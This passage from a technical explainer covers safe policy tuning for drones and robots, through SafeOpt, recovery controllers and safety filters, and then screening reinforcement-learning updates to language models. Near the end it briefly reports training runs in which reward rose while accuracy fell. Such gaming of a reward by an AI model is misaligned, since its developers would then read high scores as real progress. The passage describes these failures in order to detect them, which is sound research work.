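The list $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $\theta$ and each setting the drone has flown, and the table $K$ holds the values between those settings. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_n$ is the noise in a single score. The prediction is near the measured score and $s$ is small when $\theta$ is close to a flown setting. As $\theta$ moves far from all of them, $\mathbf{k}$ falls to almost zero and the prediction returns to 0 with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$.

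### Choosing the next flight

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these predictions to keep the search safe. In the version that researchers first flew on a drone, the program calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound for every setting:

$$l(\theta) = \mu(\theta) - \beta\, s(\theta), \qquad u(\theta) = \mu(\theta) + \beta\, s(\theta)$$

A setting counts as safe only if the lower bound on its score is at least a threshold, $J_{\min}$. Among the safe settings, the program selects those that might be the best, meaning that their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. It also selects those that might enlarge the safe set, meaning that a score as high as their upper bound would make new settings count as safe. The drone then flies with the candidate whose score is most uncertain.

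Suppose the height-holding drone has a fixed $k_d$ and settings of $k_p$ spaced 0.1 apart. Any score of at least 0 is acceptable, $\sigma_0$ is 10, $\sigma_n$ is 1, the length scale is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. The drone flies at $k_p = 2$ and scores 12.

| $k_p$ | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 2.2 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 10.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
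| 2.4 | 10.1 | 5.4 | −0.7 |
| 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.8 | −11.8 |

The predictions are the same on the other side of 2, so the safe set runs from 1.7 to 2.3. The program excludes 2.4 even though its predicted score is 10.1, because the true score could plausibly be below 0. Within the safe set, the scores at the two ends are the most uncertain. If the drone flies at 2.3 and scores 15, the safe set expands to 1.7 through 2.8, and the next flight is at 2.8.

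### Thirty flights with a real quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first test of this method on a real robot. A Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 had to move one metre sideways and settle there within five seconds. The program tuned two gains, one for the position error and one for the speed, which together set how far the drone tilted. The score penalised position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort.

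Both gains started at −0.4, which gave a stable but poor controller. The negative sign comes from how the controller measures error. The program could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that would certainly have crashed the drone. The researchers set the threshold slightly below the starting controller's performance, because no neighbouring setting could have counted as safe if the two were equal.

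The drone made 30 flights, and none scored below the threshold. The first few stayed close to the starting gains, later flights spread out across the growing safe set, and the last ones concentrated around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues don't give a percentage improvement, but their plots show that the final controller reached its target quickly and smoothly, while the original controller responded poorly. An ordinary Bayesian search would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the uncertainty was greatest, and those gains would have made the drone unstable.

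In this experiment, the only requirement for safety was a high enough score. The researchers argue that an unstable controller will usually score badly if the flight is long enough, although five seconds may be too short to reveal a slow oscillation.

### Safety limits separate from the score

A later experiment showed what can go wrong when the score is the only safety measure. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) used the same type of drone with a more sophisticated controller. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone responds, and a damping ratio, which limits overshoot. The time constant started at 0.9 and the damping ratio at 0.8.

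This time the score measured only the tracking error. The program classified time constants down to 0.3 as safe, because a fast response reduces the error. But a controller that aggressive also amplifies measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. Mysore and colleagues had a similar problem with Neuroflight, which tracked well even though its motor commands were rough.

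The researchers then added a second safety condition, that the drone must never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second. The program made a separate prediction for each condition, and a setting had to pass the lower-bound test for all of them. The program now increased the damping instead of making the drone more and more aggressive, and it stopped before breaking the rotation limit.

The same conditions worked when the drone flew in a circle with a one-metre radius, with the average tracking error also limited to 0.2 metres. The researchers first tuned the controller at 1 metre per second. They then included the speed in the kernel, so that slow flights also provided evidence about slightly faster ones. This let them safely raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second, where the best controller was less aggressive than at 1 metre per second.

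### A search without gradients

Like a screened policy-gradient update, SafeOpt must choose new parameters with which the drone can fly safely. It does so without estimating a gradient.

Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that gradient methods waste flights trying many similar settings to estimate a slope, and can then get stuck at a local optimum. SafeOpt reuses all earlier flights and can move directly to a distant part of the safe set. Because each flight produces one score for one setting, however many actions it contains, SafeOpt also avoids the importance weights that make long flights hard to use for testing a candidate policy.

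Gradient methods also have an advantage, because their steps are usually short and the next controller tends to resemble one that already works. An ordinary Bayesian search often picks settings far from the start because they are the most informative, which can crash a drone early on. SafeOpt uses its lower bound to prevent such jumps.

The two approaches can work together. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, used learned safety limits to restrict reinforcement-learning updates. Their policy was a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the drone to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. After each flight, the program recorded the worst violation of each limit, $z$, where a negative value is safe. A Gaussian process then predicted $z$ for other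 parameters, and each update had to satisfy

$$\mu_z(\theta') + \Phi^{-1}(p)\, s_z(\theta') \le 0$$

Here $p$ is the required probability of safety, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With $p = 0.9$, the predicted violation had to be at least 1.28 standard deviations below zero. If the ordinary update failed this test, the program searched for one that passed, as in projection onto a safe region.

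In simulation, a quadrotor had to reach a target in wind while staying within limits on its position, tilt and commands. The controller's model started with errors of about 20% in eight values. Learning could change only two of them, the strength of gravity and vertical thrust, plus a safety margin. Over 50 flights, the learned limits reduced unsafe flights by 57% and 64% in two versions of the method, one of which began with five earlier data points. Performance also improved faster than without the learned limits.

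These results don't show that the method can keep a drone safe throughout training, because the starting controller already broke the limits and early predictions of safety were poor. When no update met the required probability, the program lowered $p$ until one did. Even at $p = 0.9$, an accurate model would allow an average of up to five violations of each limit in 50 flights. The experiment used Q-learning, which learns the value of actions, rather than policy gradients, although Airaldi and colleagues designed the restriction to work with both.

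### When the confidence bounds are wrong

SafeOpt's safety depends on the true score lying above the lower bound. If the engineer chooses too long a length scale, the program will underestimate the uncertainty at settings far from those already tested. In the worked example, with a length scale of 10 instead of 1, SafeOpt would treat every gain up to 5.7 as safe after one flight at a gain of 2, although the drone becomes unstable at 5.

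The program can't safely learn the length scale during the flights, because an early wrong estimate could cause a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore set a short, fixed length scale before their experiments, which makes the search safer but increases the number of flights.

The factor $\beta$ is harder to choose. A theorem in the same paper guarantees that every bound holds throughout the search, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

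$$\beta = B + 4\sigma_n \sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the flights so far could reveal about the score, and $B$ is an upper limit on the true score function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers have no reliable way to work out $B$ from what they know about a machine. Most experiments simply set $\beta$ to 2 or 3. Both Parrot drone studies used 2, at least in their experiments with linear control.

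A fixed $\beta$ also does not account for the way risk accumulates over many flights. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a setting whose lower bound sits exactly on the threshold has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe when $\beta$ is 2. Over thirty independent flights at such settings, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 50%. With $\beta$ at 3, that chance falls to about 4%. The real search was probably less risky, because many of its flights were well inside the safe set.

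*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested the usual shortcut on an artificial function with a norm of 10. The table shows how many searches out of 10,000 tried at least one unsafe setting.

| How the search chose $\beta$ | Unsafe searches |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| From the formula, with the correct norm of 10 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the shortcut removes the guarantee, but we can't tell from a single artificial function how often a real drone would crash. Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem either. In the worked example, a $\beta$ of 10 would leave only the starting gain in the safe set, and the search would get stuck.

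The same paper proposes LoSBO, which bases safety on two quantities that engineers may find easier to estimate: the steepest possible slope of the score, $L$, and the largest possible error in a measured score, $E$. A flight that scores $y$ proves that every setting within a distance of

$$\frac{y - E - J_{\min}}{L}$$

is safe. If the drone scores 12 at $k_p = 2$, with $E = 2$ and $L = 25$, all gains within 0.4 are safe. The Gaussian process then serves only to choose among the safe settings, so an error in it can't cause a crash. But $L$ has to cover the steepest part of the whole range. In the height-holding example, the cost of an endless flight had a slope of about 3,100 just inside the stability limit, and a value that large would make the search extremely slow.

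Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from the data instead. Their program generates many random functions that fit the recorded scores and uses their norms to choose a cautious value of $B$. They tested the method on reinforcement-learning policies in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than earlier methods. Their guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which an engineer can't check on a new machine.

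### When the drone changes during the search

SafeOpt also assumes that a setting's score stays the same from one flight to the next. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, tested what happens when the score changes. They tuned four position gains on a Crazyflie 2.1 drone and, partway through, cut the gains of its separate attitude controller to 40% of their normal values.

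Their own method compares each new score with the prediction. If the difference is too large for noise and uncertainty to explain, the program discards the old data, returns to a trusted set of gains and restarts the search. This check detects a change only after a flight, so it can't prevent a crash during that flight.

On the real drone, standard SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs whether it had stopped exploring before the change or kept exploring. The new method never crashed, but ten runs are too few to establish the difference, since a method that crashed 20% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of completing all ten. The simulation, which used a milder change, gave clearer results. SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs when it kept exploring, while the new method never crashed. SafeOpt also never crashed in simulation if it had stopped exploring before the change, so the main danger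 was exploring with an outdated safe set.

### More than a few parameters

The real drones in these experiments each had two or four adjustable gains. The Parrot program's 10,000 combinations came from 100 values for each of its two gains. With four gains, 100 values per gain would give 100 million combinations. No computer could list the combinations for a neural network with 5,636 parameters at the same spacing.

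A search method can avoid listing every combination of gains, as a variant of LoSBO does, but the drone still needs enough flights to gather evidence about them. If one flight provides evidence about an interval 0.7 wide, about 7 flights cover the range from 0 to 5 for one gain. Covering the same range for ten gains would take at least 280 million flights. SafeOpt doesn't have to cover the whole range, but it uses flights to explore the edge of the safe set. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) found that exploring this edge for its own sake hurt performance, and more so with two parameters than with one, because more of the edge was irrelevant to finding the best setting.

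Tokmak and colleagues reduce computation by searching small local regions separately. The function may also be smoother within a region, which allows less cautious bounds there. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists both safe tuning and controllers with more parameters as open research directions. For now, SafeOpt suits a conventional controller with a few gains much better than a large neural network.

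### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt enlarges its safe set from the starting point, so it normally can't cross a wide unsafe gap. *BOATS* (2024) shows this with one parameter that is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best value is 14, but a search that starts in the lower range never finds it.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by stopping a bad trial before it does damage. The program first explores the region around the known safe policy, as SafeOpt does. It then tests safe policies from different starting states to find which states each one can recover from. After that, it tries parameters from outside the safe region. If the machine reaches the edge of the states from which it can recover, the program switches to a policy that can still recover. If the trial finishes without a switch, the program has found new safe parameters and can explore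 around them.

The researchers tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. Under their assumptions, GoSafe eventually finds the best safe policy anywhere in the search range, with a high probability of avoiding failures on the way. The search is larger, though, because GoSafe has to learn about combinations of parameters and starting states. A drone would also need to measure its state and switch policies quickly enough to recover before it hit the floor.

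## Backup controllers for when a bad policy is already running

A dangerous update can reach the drone untested, or pass its test flights because they missed a rare failure. Worn motors can also make a tested policy unsafe. Preventing a crash then requires a safeguard that acts during the flight. An engineer can let a trusted controller do all the flying while the network learns from the recordings. If the policy flies the drone, a monitor can switch to a recovery policy in an emergency, or a filter can correct each command before it reaches the motors.

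### A trusted controller does the flying

In *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a model predictive controller flies the drone during training while the network learns to copy the controller's commands, so the network never flies the drone before it is trained.

Simple copying has a known weakness. The controller flies well, so its recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. When the network flies alone, small errors take it to states that the recordings don't cover. PLATO therefore pulls the controller partway towards the network's choices. At each step the controller looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

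$$J_t(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $J_t$ is the predicted cost of the rest of the flight, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. If the cost is roughly quadratic, the command is a weighted average of what the controller and the network would each choose. Suppose the controller would accelerate upwards at 2 m/s² and the network downwards at 2 m/s². High above the floor, where a mistake costs little, the two might have equal weight and the drone would hold its speed. Near the floor the controller's choice might count nine times as much, and the drone would accelerate upwards at 1.6 m/s². The network always trains on the command that the controller would have given without the pull.

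Kahn and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadrotor in a winding canyon and a dense forest, training ten policies with each method. PLATO averaged less than one crash per training iteration of two minutes' flight, about the same as the predictive controller flying without any pull. With DAgger and coaching, which mix the network's commands with the controller's during training, the quadrotor began to crash often as the network's share of the flying grew, although a carefully chosen schedule reduced the number of crashes.

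The difference was clearest when the drone moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. Methods that let the network fly the drone crashed many times, because a policy trained only in the canyon could not fly through trees. PLATO still averaged less than one crash. Even so, a real drone couldn't survive anything close to one crash every two minutes. The controller also needs a rough model of the drone and accurate measurements of its full state, which may require a motion-capture system.

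Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors*, used a similar method to train a policy on a real Parrot Bebop 2 drone. Their controller balanced following the network against staying near a path known to be free of obstacles. When they let the unfinished network explore by itself, it collided and they couldn't complete the training. With either a weak or a very strong pull towards the path, training was free of collisions but the finished policy collided in tests. The very strong pull failed because the drone rarely left the path, so its training included too few mistakes. Only the intermediate setting avoided collisions in both training and testing.

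Both methods use supervised learning rather than a policy gradient, so the network learns to imitate its teacher, and training doesn't directly reward it for doing better. The network must also eventually fly without the teacher, and the first time it does carries the same risks as flying any other untested policy.

A simple controller can also run alongside the network. During training, *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* added the network's output to that of a weak controller that turned the drone towards level. Training was in simulation and started from random positions, some upside down. Without the weak controller, the drone sometimes spun so fast that the simulation broke down, and the gradient was very small when the drone was upside down. The controller steadied the learning, but unlike SCPO's backup, it couldn't keep the drone safe by itself. When it ran alone,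 a drone that started at high speed flew away.

The finished policy hit the ground in 4% of 100 random simulated starts, compared with 71% for a conventional predictive controller. When the researchers threw the real quadrotor by hand, it recovered from starts where it was nearly upside down and moving at about 5 metres per second.

### Switching to a recovery policy

A policy-gradient algorithm normally needs data from its own policy, so that policy has to control the system at least some of the time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let a learning policy control a real four-legged robot until the robot came close to falling. A recovery controller then took over and steadied it.

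The recovery controller took over if the robot's body was lower than 0.2 metres or higher than 0.3, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. Returning control as soon as the robot was back within these limits could cause rapid switching between the two policies. In simulation, the program therefore used an approximate model to predict the next few steps under the learning policy, and returned control only if all of them were within the limits. The real robot lacked the computing power for this, so its recovery controller kept control for one second.

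Each step under the recovery controller reduced the learning policy's reward by 1. The program recorded the action the learning policy proposed, even when the robot carried out a different one. Training therefore discouraged actions that led to a takeover.

| Task on the real robot | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under recovery control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | from 20% to near 0% |
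| Walking with feet close together | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | from 82.5% to 67.5% |

The count of four falls comes from Google's own account, *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022). In efficient walking, the learning policy was almost fully in control by the end and used 34% less energy than the robot's normal trot. This is good evidence that it had learned to walk safely. In two-leg balance, the recovery controller was still active for two-thirds of the steps, so the small number of falls is better evidence of the recovery controller's reliability than of the policy's.

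The limits and the hand-back rule both involve a trade-off. Yang and colleagues varied them in simulations of walking with the feet close together, with 13,600 training runs per setting. The table gives averages.

| Prediction before handing back | Limits on sideways speed and roll | Falls | Uses of recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | normal | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s | normal | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
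| 0.32 s | normal | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 0.16 s | half of normal | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

Predicting further ahead reduced falls but also slightly reduced the reward. Halving the limits cut the reward by more than half, and the fall counts varied too much between repetitions to show a clear benefit.

Switching to a recovery policy can itself destabilize the robot. In simulation, the robot fell in 9.5% of runs while learning the pace gait, in which the legs on each side move together. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wobble when that policy took over. They also acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes fails to save the robot.

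### Taking over in time

A backup controller can help only if the drone has enough height left. Suppose the height-holding drone is hovering 1 metre above the floor when a bad policy makes it accelerate downward at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of free fall. The backup can command an upward acceleration of at most 5 m/s², and the motors still have a lag of 0.1 seconds.

| Height at takeover | Time since the fall began | Speed of descent | Lowest point |
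|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.28 s | 1.4 m/s | 0.32 m |
| 0.7 m | 0.35 s | 1.7 m/s | 0.05 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.40 s | 2.0 m/s | hits the floor |

The backup has about a third of a second to take over. If the monitor detected the fall at 0.7 metres but took another 0.05 seconds to switch controllers, the drone would crash.

The height needed for recovery depends on the speed of descent, $v$. For this drone it is roughly

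$$h = \frac{(v+1)^2}{10} - 0.1$$

in metres, with $v$ in metres per second. At 1 m/s the drone needs 0.3 metres, and at 2 m/s it needs 0.8. A monitor that checks only height would therefore take over too late in a fast fall or too early in a slow descent.

Other failures develop much more slowly. At a gain of 8, the swing takes about ten seconds to grow large enough to reach the floor, so even a slow monitor could respond.

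The backup also depends on the same motors and battery as the policy. If a weak battery reduced the drone's maximum upward acceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², a takeover at 0.8 metres would stop it 6 centimetres above the floor. An engineer who had assumed a full battery when calculating the takeover height would have lost most of the safety margin.

*SAC-Loco* (2025) trains a neural network to decide when a walking robot should switch to its safe policy. The researchers start the robot in dangerous states, run the safe policy and record whether the robot recovers. The network learns from these results to predict the chance of recovery, and the safe policy takes over when the predicted chance falls below a threshold. The decision therefore reflects what the safe policy can actually do, but the prediction may be wrong in states unlike those in the training data.

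### Correcting each command

A filter can act before the drone needs rescuing. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a safety layer to a policy network. The layer changes each action only as much as needed to keep a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall, within its limit.

The layer relies on a simple prediction. If the quantity is now $c$, action $a$ should change it to about $c + q^\top a$, where a small neural network calculates the sensitivities $q$ from the current state. If the limit is $C$ and only one limit is at risk, the corrected action is

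$$a^* = a - \max\left(0,\ \frac{c + q^\top a - C}{q^\top q}\right) q$$

Suppose the drone must not descend faster than 1 m/s. It is descending at 0.95 m/s when the policy commands an acceleration of −4 m/s², with 0.02 seconds between commands. Without motor lag, this command would increase the descent speed to 1.03 m/s. Since $q$ is −0.02, the formula changes the command to −2.5 m/s², which brings the speed exactly to the limit.

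A direct limit on height would work badly, because one command hardly affects height before the next one arrives. Moving the drone by 1 centimetre in 0.02 seconds takes an acceleration of 50 m/s². Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by starting corrections before the object reached the real boundary. In a corridor 1 unit wide, the layer began to steer a simulated spaceship away from the wall when it was 0.05 units away.

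DDPG with the safety layer had no violations across four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, with ten training runs per task. Large penalties near the boundary didn't prevent violations, and on the spaceship tasks DDPG learned successfully only with the layer. But the layer first needed data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes could end in violations. A real drone would need another safeguard during the flights that collect this data.

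### How a filter distorts learning

The filter would also change a command of −10 m/s² to −2.5 m/s². The drone flies the same way and earns the same return whether the command is −4 or −10 m/s², so its flights provide no evidence that −10 is worse.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and analyse its effect on the policy gradient. Suppose the policy's mean command is −4 m/s² and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The filter then changes about 99.9% of the policy's commands to −2.5. The returns don't depend on which of these commands the policy chose, so on average the commands contribute almost exactly zero to the gradient. That leaves only noise, which could move the mean to −5 as easily as to −3.

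An engineer can treat the filter as part of the drone's surroundings or as the last layer of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues proved that both choices give identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions at random and use a critic that predicts returns from states alone. For deterministic policies, the updates can differ. If the filter is part of the policy, the gradient has to pass through it, which always removes the component in the direction of the correction. If the filter is part of the surroundings, the critic has to learn its effect from data. An accurate critic loses the same component, though errors in the critic may happen to leave a useful gradient in that direction.

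One state of a simulated quadrotor illustrates the problem. After 50 updates with the filter treated as part of the environment, the policy still chose an unsafe action in that state. The filter's correction did not produce the best safe action either.

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - a^*\rVert^2$$

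In the drone example, the penalty is now $2.25w$ for a command of −4 and $56.25w$ for a command of −10, so the gradient again points toward the command closer to safety. With A2C, this penalty significantly improved the return on a pendulum and a quadrotor but slightly reduced it on a navigation task. With TD3, whose policy is deterministic, several runs failed to learn when the filter was part of the policy. Extra penalties fixed this, but passing gradients through the filter required two to ten times as much computation.

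*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves, however, that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to respect the safety limits. This is compatible with the results on aliasing, because a good solution can exist even if the gradient makes it hard to find. The proof covers the policy and filter together, so the policy may still be unsafe without the filter.

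### Making the task harder gradually

Ren and colleagues limit risk by controlling how fast their agile quadrotor has to fly its course. They do not describe a recovery controller for it.

A number $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the timing of the course without changing its shape. Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the required speed by 11% and the required acceleration by 23%. After each flight, the program adjusts $\alpha$ to reduce

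$$\lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_k \Psi(E_k - E_{\max})$$

$E_k$ is the predicted tracking error at step $k$, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable error. The function $\Psi$ is close to zero while the error is well below the limit and rises steadily once the error exceeds it. The first term speeds up the course when the drone is tracking well, and the second slows it down when the predicted error is too large.

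The prediction uses the most recent real flight and a model of the drone that the program keeps correcting. In a simulated wind of 5 metres per second, with tracking error limited to 0.35 metres, a version without the learned corrections got no faster than 4.7 metres per second. With the corrections, one update cut the tracking error to about a quarter of the other version's, and the drone eventually reached 6.8 metres per second within the limit. On an inspection course with a fan blowing across it, the same approach cut the real drone's time from 12 seconds to 7.

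This protects the drone from a course that is too fast for its current policy, but it can't stop a bad update, such as one that makes $k_d$ negative, from causing a crash on a slow course. The error limit is only a penalty, and the program adjusts $\alpha$ after a flight, when the drone may already have crashed. The experiments used motion capture to get accurate position data, and Ren and colleagues note that fast flight with onboard sensors would add noise and delay.

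### Can a backup hide an unsafe policy?

Cao and colleagues object that a filter doesn't make the policy's parameters safe. Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor results support this objection, because the policy still depended on the filter after 50 updates.

Some researchers accept this dependence. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the robot uses the same filter during and after training, and the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) found that the return fell when PPO trained without the filter's effect, because the policy hadn't adapted to the filter. Both results support keeping the filter on after training.

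The main argument for a backup controller is that no check before flight catches every unsafe policy. Test flights, scenario checks and certified regions can all miss one, and a drone without a backup then has no protection.

The objection therefore does little to justify removing the backup, but it is a strong reason not to treat crash-free flights as proof that the policy is safe. Suppose a drone's policy needs rescuing in 10% of flights and the backup succeeds 95% of the time, so the drone crashes in 0.5% of flights. If a bad update raises the share of flights that need a rescue to 40%, the crash rate rises to 2%. The chance of no crash in the next 20 flights is still 67%, but the backup will take over in about eight of them.

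An engineer who counts every takeover as a failure would notice the bad update within those 20 flights and could reload the previous parameters. The engineer also needs to track small corrections by a filter, because a policy that constantly relies on them may never trigger a full takeover. Before approving an update, the engineer can turn off the backup in a simulator and measure how often the policy crashes.

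## Screening updates to language models

Developers also use policy gradients to train chat models and coding assistants. The prompt, the text the model receives, takes the place of the drone's state. The model's whole response is the action, a grader's score is the reward, and the network's weights are the parameters. The models in this section have between one billion and several hundred billion parameters.

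A language model writes its response, $y$, to a prompt, $x$, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. As with the actions in a flight, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the whole response:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens already written. REINFORCE works as it did for the drone, making high-scoring responses more likely. Each response usually earns a single reward, so the reward and the return are the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) also uses this setup.

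For a maths problem, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. For open-ended questions, it is often a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. It assigns each response a number $r$ so that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. A language model can also score the response against a written list of criteria.

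Many of these programs use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to one prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing, as in the simulated auctions where every bid lost.

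Several of the drone's problems also occur in language models. Gradient estimates are noisy, and a small change in the weights can change an early token, which then affects every token after it. Training can also collapse suddenly after a long period of progress.

The definition of safety is harder to apply to language models. An engineer can calculate that the height-holding drone becomes unstable at a gain of 5, but researchers have no agreed boundary between safe and unsafe weights for a chat model. A crash is also easy to detect, while the harm in a response may depend on who asked and what they do next. But a bad response during training normally goes to a grader and hurts nobody, unless the model is training with access to live tools. The risk is therefore usually greatest when developers release a new model to users.

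### Collapse during training

*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding model that collapsed during training. According to an automated analysis of the run, the model stopped learning at step 17. Over 29 logged steps, its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and its reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. By the end, the model was also writing nearly four times as many tokens per turn.

Rounding error is one cause of such collapses. Most training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to calculate gradients. Computers round after each addition, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different totals. The programs therefore assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights.

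*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch alone can ruin training. The researchers built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities exactly match the training program's, and compared it with a standard generator. With REINFORCE and a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard run improved until about step 280. Its score on held-out competition maths problems then fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534.

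A smaller model trained with GRPO also collapsed. Its training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. GRPO clips probability ratios as PPO does, but the clipping didn't prevent the collapse. The measured KL divergence gave no early warning either, because it stayed close to its value in the stable run for the first 700 steps.

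The mismatch can even reverse the effect of an update. In the first 10 steps of another test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by their advantages, compared with none under VeXact. The researchers changed only the mismatch, so this is strong evidence that it was the cause, although they tested mainly on mathematics.

A few tokens can cause most of the damage to training. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that the generator gave some tokens a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave them only about 0.01. For the other tokens in those responses, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. In the VeXact experiments, limiting the weight of such tokens and discarding responses with a large total mismatch nearly matched the stable run. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and recommends repeatedly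 halving the learning rate.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy drop abruptly after apparent success in two model families and with five training recipes. They propose a different cause: training concentrates probability on one way of solving each problem until the model can no longer use the others, and it then fails on problems that need them.

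Two of the five recipes included a fixed KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which the theory predicts won't always help. Suppose two strategies start out equally likely, one earns 0.1 more reward on average, and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. The best policy under the penalty uses the better strategy $e^{0.1/0.01}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the other.

They also propose a warning index. For each of the $G$ responses in a group, $v_i$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the network's outputs:

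$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i v_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The index is about 1 if the responses are unrelated and equals $G$ if their gradients are identical. In the published runs, it passed an alarm level of 1.013 before accuracy fell. That supports the theory but doesn't prove that lost strategies caused the drop, and the cause may differ from run to run.

Chance also affects whether training collapses. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the training accuracy of a small Gemma 4 model fell to zero, but a second run with the same seeds didn't collapse.

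Failures are hardest to detect when the reward stays high. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied training without correct answers, in which the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In runs that collapsed, the network gave the same answer to every input, so the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell to chance. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of failed runs, Verma (2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

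Recovering from a collapse is much easier with a language model than with a drone, provided an engineer notices it. *Long-MDR* (2026) checks for a sharp drop in the randomness of the model's choices, reloads the last checkpoint from before the drop, and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger reward for varied behaviour. A collapsed model is unlikely to pass a release test. Models that have become harmful but still perform well are harder to catch.

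### A statistical test of the candidate model

Chittepu and colleagues apply the high-confidence test described earlier to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model learns from people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. As before, the program trains and tests the candidate on separate data.

Testing is easier than with a drone because the candidate can answer the test prompts itself without danger, so the program needs no importance weights. If the $m$ test responses have an average cost of $\bar c$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the candidate passes when

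$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

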